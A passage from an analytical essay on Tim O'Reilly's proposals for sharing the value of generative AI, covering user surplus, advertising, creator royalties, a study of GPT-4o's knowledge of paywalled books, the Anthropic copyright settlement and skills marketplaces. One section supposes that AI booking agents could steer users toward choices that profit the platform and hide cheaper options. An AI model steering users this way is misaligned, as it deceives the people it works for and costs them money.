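The best-known estimate of what users gain comes from the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*. They asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98. For 82 million users, that comes to about $97 billion over 2024, when the leading companies earned roughly $7 billion in revenue from generative AI.

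On those figures, users gained almost $14 for every dollar of sales. But the maxim compares gains with what owners keep, and OpenAI's owners were losing money. AI companies therefore pass the total comparison even more easily than Amazon does, and the result is just as uninformative.

The $97 billion is also the wrong number for judging any one company, because it measures the loss if all generative AI disappeared. A user who lost only ChatGPT could switch to Claude or Gemini and would probably lose much less than $98 a month in value. A small number of heavy users can also raise an average considerably.

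The estimate covers only American consumers. It leaves out businesses, which buy a large part of what AI companies sell, and everyone in other countries, so the full gain to customers is probably much larger. It also leaves out people who may have lost something without using AI: workers whose employers replaced them, creators whose work went into the models, and people who live near data centers and may pay more for electricity. A group-by-group comparison needs figures for these people, which a survey of users can't supply.

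The comparison over time is harder for AI companies than for Amazon. Revenue has risen from roughly $7 billion in 2024 to an annualized $100 billion for just two companies, but the figures cover different companies, and higher sales may only mean that more people use AI for more valuable work. A better measure would track what customers pay for the same work each year and how much of that price the developer keeps as profit. Anthropic's listing will help a little, because public companies must report their profits regularly.

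### Advertising and the choices of agents

O'Reilly's research on Amazon applies to AI most directly in advertising. In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* that it would test ads for American users of its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It promised to label the ads, place them below the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT says. In February, Anthropic said in *Claude is a space to think* that Claude would stay free of advertising.

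Labeled advertisements below an answer need not harm anyone, and they can pay for a service that many people would otherwise go without. Google's early advertisements were also separate from its search results, but paid results later displaced the best matches. The chatbot equivalent of those paid results would be an advertisement that changes the answer.

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a hotel, could steer users without showing any advertisements. O'Reilly asks who decides, and on what basis, when ChatGPT shows a user Booking.com instead of Airbnb. OpenAI says that commercial considerations play no part. O'Reilly finds this "hard to take at face value", but he offers no evidence against it. He wants agents to follow the original principle of organic search and choose the best result for the user, whatever it earns the platform.

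A company could extract more rent through an AI agent than through a page of search results. An Amazon shopper who distrusts the first kettle can scroll down to the others. Someone who asks an agent to book a room may see only the room it chose and never learn that a similar one cost $20 less. Outsiders could look for bias by giving an agent the same request many times and comparing its choices on price and quality. But a good agent also considers what it knows about the user, so a choice that looks odd to outsiders might suit that user.

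### From disclosure to protocols

O'Reilly and Strauss started the AI Disclosures Project in early 2024 partly because they had found platforms hard to study from outside. Amazon's and Google's financial results showed roughly when they began to earn more from advertising, but not what product changes made this possible. Those changes would have appeared in operating metrics, the internal measurements a company uses to manage its product, such as how often people click on a paid result. O'Reilly and Strauss wanted AI companies to disclose such metrics early, so that regulators would have a record of a good service to compare with later versions.

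They concluded that there was no longer political support for such rules, and turned to protocols. O'Reilly regards a protocol as a disclosure with a practical function. When a web browser requests a page, for example, it tells the server what kind of program it is so that the server can respond accordingly. Nobody has to file a report with a regulator, and the exchange leaves something for outsiders to inspect. Protocols also influence who can compete, because they determine which products work together.

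O'Reilly then turned to mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts with a desired outcome and works out rules under which self-interested people will produce it. The AI Disclosures Project's *Missing Mechanisms for the Human+AI Economy* lists several prototypes, including an open specification for portable AI memory. A chatbot that has learned a user's projects and preferences over two years is hard to leave. If the user could take that memory to a competitor, the company would have less power to raise its price or let its service get worse.

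Such tools depend on companies being willing to adopt them, and the company with the most users has the least to gain from making it easy to leave. Protocols also can't fully replace the disclosure O'Reilly and Strauss wanted. A shared protocol may let a chatbot connect to both Booking.com and Airbnb, but it doesn't reveal why the chatbot chose one of them. A regulator would still need the company's operating metrics to find that out.

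## Applying the test to training on creators' work

Writers, artists and programmers made much of the work that AI models learn from, and few of them agreed to its use, so they are a natural case for the group-by-group comparison. O'Reilly has proposed unusually practical remedies for them, and as the head of a publisher he has a stake in the outcome.

### Creators as suppliers

In his 2024 essay "How to Fix 'AI's Original Sin'", O'Reilly asks how to divide the value that generative AI creates "in proportion to the role that various parties play in creating it". He doesn't quote the maxim there. This proportional standard is closer to the stricter benchmark in his research on rents, which compares rewards with contributions.

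O'Reilly compares AI answers with web search. A search engine also reads copyrighted pages, but its short extracts send readers to the site, which can show them advertisements or sell them a subscription. Very few sites opt out, which he takes as evidence that they benefit. An AI summary of a news article may tell readers all they wanted to know, so they never visit the site. O'Reilly calls this an "extractive dead end", because if publishers lose their income, AI companies lose their supply of carefully edited material.

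The warning is most convincing for news, because a model can't learn about this week's events from last year's articles. But it gives no single company much reason to pay. A developer that supports a newspaper bears the whole cost, while its competitors can read the same articles.

O'Reilly gives AI developers three guidelines:

1. Train on copyrighted material that is freely available, but respect paywalls, terms of service and machine-readable signals such as robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone.
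2. Produce outputs that respect what the developer can find out about their sources and who owns them.
3. Pay for the output, not the training. If owners would rather earn money from their work themselves, send readers to them instead of reproducing it.

The third guideline reflects his distrust of the multimillion-dollar licences that some publishers have sold. Only the richest AI companies can afford them, which makes it harder for smaller developers and open models to compete. He also doubts that the fees can support creative work in the long run: "Once you've licensed the chicken, the licensee gets the eggs." The money also often stays with intermediaries instead of reaching the creators.

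The chicken argument depends on the price. A large enough fee can cover future use in advance, and the seller keeps it even if the AI product fails. A lump sum is a bad deal mainly when the seller underestimates how much the buyer will use the work. Paying for outputs doesn't stop intermediaries from taking a share, because they can take one from royalties too. Created by Humans, a marketplace described in Publishers Weekly's *Created by Humans Launches AI Rights Platform for Authors* (2025), addresses that problem more directly by letting authors set their own terms for training and for use in answers.

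### How O'Reilly Answers pays authors

A company can pay creators for an output only if it knows whose work went into it. O'Reilly's solution is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents fetched for the question. His company uses RAG in Answers, a feature it built with the start-up Miso for its online learning platform.

A subscriber types a question, and the software searches the platform's books and videos for the most relevant passages. Language models evaluate those passages and use them to write an answer with links to the sources. Because the company can tell which works the system used, it can pay their authors in proportion to each work's role in the answer. Across the platform, part of the subscription revenue goes to copyright holders, mostly according to use.

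An invented example shows how the last step might work. An answer about slow databases draws on six passages from book A, three from book B and one from book C. If the company sets aside 10 cents for the answer and counts every passage equally, A earns 6 cents, B earns 3 and C earns 1.

Counting the passages an answer draws from a book measures how much the book is used, which can differ from how much it adds. If an answer draws on book A, but another book on the platform explains everything in A equally well, the answer would be just as good without A. By Brandenburger and Stuart's measure, A's added value is then zero, and so is the other book's. Paying for use is the better rule if the aim is to keep people writing, because paying for added value would give both authors nothing.

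"And if we can do it, we know that others can too," O'Reilly writes, but his company has an easier job than OpenAI or Google. It has paying subscribers and contracts with its suppliers. A general chatbot has many free users and draws on millions of websites whose owners its developer may not be able to identify.

Answers also leaves some creators unpaid. The 2024 version ran on Meta's Llama 3. In a 2025 essay for O'Reilly Media, Tim O'Reilly cited reports that Meta had trained Llama on LibGen, a database of pirated books. Authors earn royalties when Answers retrieves their passages, but the people whose writing Meta used to train Llama earn none for that use.

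### Content ID and its limits

O'Reilly's favorite precedent is YouTube's Content ID. Music companies wanted YouTube to take down videos that used their songs without permission. YouTube instead built a system that compares each upload with recordings supplied by copyright owners. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video, track its audience or collect its ad revenue, sometimes sharing it with the uploader.

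In *Missing Mechanisms for the Agentic Economy*, a 2026 essay also published in his newsletter Asimov's Addendum, O'Reilly presents this as a lesson in mechanism design. A video that could earn $100 from ads earns nothing once YouTube removes it. Sharing the $100 gives the music company, the uploader and YouTube each a reason to leave it up.

The music companies had a strong bargaining position because they could demand removal. Authors have much less bargaining power if the law lets AI companies train on their books without permission. Content ID also depends on YouTube controlling both the uploads and the advertising money, whereas O'Reilly wants mechanisms "that no single gatekeeper can control".

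Matching is also harder for AI. Content ID looks for copies of particular recordings, but a model blends what it learns from millions of works. In a talk summarized in *A Participatory Content-Aware Web* (2025), O'Reilly compared this to grinding a steak into hamburger, which nobody can turn back into steak. He and his colleague Mike Loukides gave a more exact explanation in a 2023 article republished by Diplomatic Courier. A model that has written "To be" may continue with "or" because its training made that word probable, but nobody can trace the choice to a copy of *Hamlet*.

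A company could instead pay the creators whose work most resembles the output, but similarity alone can't show who influenced whom. O'Reilly gives the example of a song that sounds like Taylor Swift. If 99 of the 100 closest matches are by her imitators and the system pays all 100 equally, Swift receives 1 percent of the money.

O'Reilly suggests that a system asked to write like Stephen King could retrieve some representation of King's work and pay King for it. A user unwilling to pay would get generic horror. O'Reilly admits that this depends on "rather naive assumptions" about serving millions of creators. The scheme also requires the developer to keep its model from imitating King for free, which may be difficult if the model learned from his novels in training.

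Even when a citation is possible, readers who already have a good answer may not click on the link, and credit without visitors doesn't pay a website's costs. O'Reilly's third guideline is therefore to negotiate a payment when an AI service doesn't send traffic.

### OpenAI and the paywalled books

O'Reilly says OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, texted him on April 22, 2022, before ChatGPT existed, to ask about training GPT-4 on O'Reilly books. On a call a few days later, O'Reilly said he could license them only if OpenAI had a way to track their use and pay the authors. By O'Reilly's account, Altman called the idea very interesting and promised to get back to him, but "never did."

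In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) looked for signs that OpenAI had used the books anyway. They tested three OpenAI models on 34 O'Reilly books, divided into 13,962 passages of about 120 words. The publisher puts some chapters and short extracts online for free and keeps the rest behind a paywall, so the researchers could test free and paywalled text separately.

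The researchers gave each model the original passage and three paraphrases written by another company's model, then asked it to pick the original. They repeated each question with the four options in all 24 orders so that a bias toward the first answer would not affect the result. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, picked the original 78 percent of the time even for books published after its training data ended.

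A high success rate therefore doesn't prove that a model has seen a book. The researchers compared the model's success rate on older books, which it could have seen, with its rate on newer ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen older book scores higher than a randomly chosen newer one. A result of 0.5 means no difference, and 1 means that every older book scores higher than every newer one.

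GPT-4o scored 0.82 on paywalled text. The test paired each of 19 older books with each of 5 newer ones, and the older book ranked higher in about 78 of the 95 pairs. The smaller GPT-4o Mini scored 0.56 and the earlier GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.54, both close to chance. GPT-4o Mini's training data ended at the same time as GPT-4o's, so a change in writing style between older and newer books probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's result. But a smaller model may also memorize less of its training data.

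The estimate is very uncertain because there were only five newer books, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 0.96. The result held when the researchers left out one book at a time. GPT-4o could have learned some passages from quotations online or from text that users pasted into ChatGPT. LibGen contained every book in the test, so it is a possible source, but the study can't show where OpenAI got any of the text.

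GPT-4o scored only 0.64 on the free text. In his 2025 essay, O'Reilly highlighted the model's apparently greater knowledge of the paywalled text, but the revised paper treats this difference as secondary because it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers matched passages for style and position.

The study gives good grounds for suspicion, but O'Reilly has drawn firmer conclusions than it supports. In the essay he called OpenAI's "unauthorized access" a clear violation of his company's terms of use, and in October 2026 he wrote that AI companies had "more or less pirated our books". He is also an interested party, since he helped design the research, runs the company that owns the books, and has a foundation that paid for part of the work. The paper discloses these interests, and the researchers released their code and numerical results so that others can check them.

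### Fair use and the Anthropic settlement

AI companies defend training as fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. They argue that a model learns patterns from books instead of republishing them. O'Reilly accepted much of this in 2023, when he and Loukides wrote, "While we pay to buy books, we don't pay to learn from them." In 2025 he wrote that generating works that compete with the original is "definitely not fair use". The two statements are compatible because only the second concerns output, but together they give him little reason to object to training on lawfully obtained books if the model's answers don't replace them.

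His case against lump-sum licences also helps the AI companies. If only rich developers can afford to license training data, a law requiring licences would protect those developers from smaller rivals.

Two American judges sided with AI companies on training in 2025, though neither ruling binds other courts. In Bartz v. Anthropic, the judge found that training on books was fair use but did not excuse Anthropic's use of pirated copies. NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* reports that Meta won Kadrey v. Meta because the authors hadn't shown that its use of their books affected the market for those books. Authors could still win if they can prove that AI answers reduced their sales, which is the harm that most concerns O'Reilly.

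Anthropic still faced a trial over the pirated copies. The two databases it had used held an estimated seven million works, according to Writer Beware's *The Anthropic Class Action Settlement*, and damages for willful infringement can reach $150,000 a work. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and, as Futurism reported, to delete the pirated files.

A judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,127 for each of the 440,490 works with a claim, after lawyers' fees and other costs. The eligible list had 482,460 works, a small fraction of those in the databases, partly because it excluded books without a registered copyright. If a publishing contract is still in force, the author and publisher normally split the money equally. Several parties filed appeals in August, and some authors and publishers who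 opted out have brought their own lawsuits.

### Whether authors end up better off

A company can obey the law and still leave authors worse off. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that, under the Bartz ruling, a company may buy a used book, scan it and train on it, and the author gets nothing. The resulting chatbot could then reduce that author's royalties by, say, $500 a year without any breach of copyright.

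A settlement payment can also exceed an author's losses. An author who receives half of a payment gets about $1,560, enough to cover roughly three years of the same loss. If the book had already stopped selling, the author is $1,560 better off, even though Anthropic used a pirated copy. Authors may also gain from using AI themselves. A fair comparison would need their earnings with and without AI, and the settlement figures include neither.

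The settlement has the weaknesses that O'Reilly sees in lump-sum licences. It compensates authors for past piracy but gives them no income from Claude's future answers, and publishers take a large share. Writer Beware estimated that the publisher Bloomsbury would receive about $21 million for 14,087 titles. Charles Graeber, one of the three lead plaintiffs, told NPR that he was "much poorer" for the case because he had turned down work to pursue it.

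Authors want credit as well as money. Stellman (2026) expected about $9,000 from the settlement, but asked for credit in the title of his piece, *Hey AI, Can You Just Give Me a Hat Tip Please?* Dan Cohen writes in his newsletter, *Humane Ingenuity*, that writers are used to others borrowing their ideas but expect attribution in return.

Credit was also central to O'Reilly's earlier, much more relaxed view of copying. In his 2002 essay "Piracy is Progressive Taxation", he argued that obscurity threatens most authors more than piracy does. Unauthorized copies might cost famous authors some sales but could help unknown ones find readers.

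O'Reilly's present position is mostly consistent with that argument. A pirated book still has the author's name on it, and a reader who likes it may buy the next one. A chatbot can pass on what is in the book without naming the author, so an unknown author may lose a sale and remain unknown. O'Reilly is less consistent when he objects to piracy itself. In 2002 he judged unauthorized copying mainly by its effect on authors, and by that standard a developer's use of LibGen matters less than whether its model replaces their books.

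### Paying experts for skills

In 2026 O'Reilly turned to selling new knowledge to AI agents in the form of "skills", which are sets of instructions for doing a job. A skill can cover a task as simple as extracting text from a PDF, but O'Reilly is more interested in skills that capture how an expert works, such as one for carrying out an environmental impact assessment. He wants experts to be able to publish and sell these skills much as they sell books.

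Part of this already exists. In October 2026 O'Reilly Media launched Expert Intelligence, which connects a customer's AI tools to the company's library and includes ready-made skills. The broader market doesn't exist yet. O'Reilly wrote in the spring that a wider community of skill creators still had no way to take part. The AI Disclosures Project lists its Skills Marketplace, which would pay authors for skills that measurably improve agents, as "work in progress". Its Open Alpha Registry, which would choose information for agents by how much it improves their work, is only a "concept note".

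Expert Intelligence may not pay authors well if AI agents use it heavily. O'Reilly Media offers unlimited use for a flat annual fee, and the product page doesn't mention royalties. Suppose a customer pays $100,000 and the company sets aside $30,000 for authors. Each passage retrieved would earn 3 cents if the customer's agents retrieve a million, but only 0.3 cents if they retrieve ten million. Tim O'Reilly rejected a similar deal in 2000, when an e-book company offered what he called "pennies per book".

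One clear advantage of skills over training data is that a buyer can measure what they add. If an agent completes 60 of 100 test jobs without a skill and 75 with it, the skill added 15. If a free skill gets the agent to 73, the paid one adds only two more, and its author can't charge much.

The toughest free competitor to a paid skill may be the model's existing knowledge. O'Reilly describes a manager at his company who asked to hire another engineer. An AI assistant first answered that the team needed one. When asked what O'Reilly's experts would say, it drew on Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* and advised the team to find out why it had so much repetitive work. O'Reilly sees this as evidence of the value of human expertise, but he also says that the model already had much of that knowledge. If naming the right book is enough to get the model to use that knowledge, a customer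 may not need to pay for the skill.
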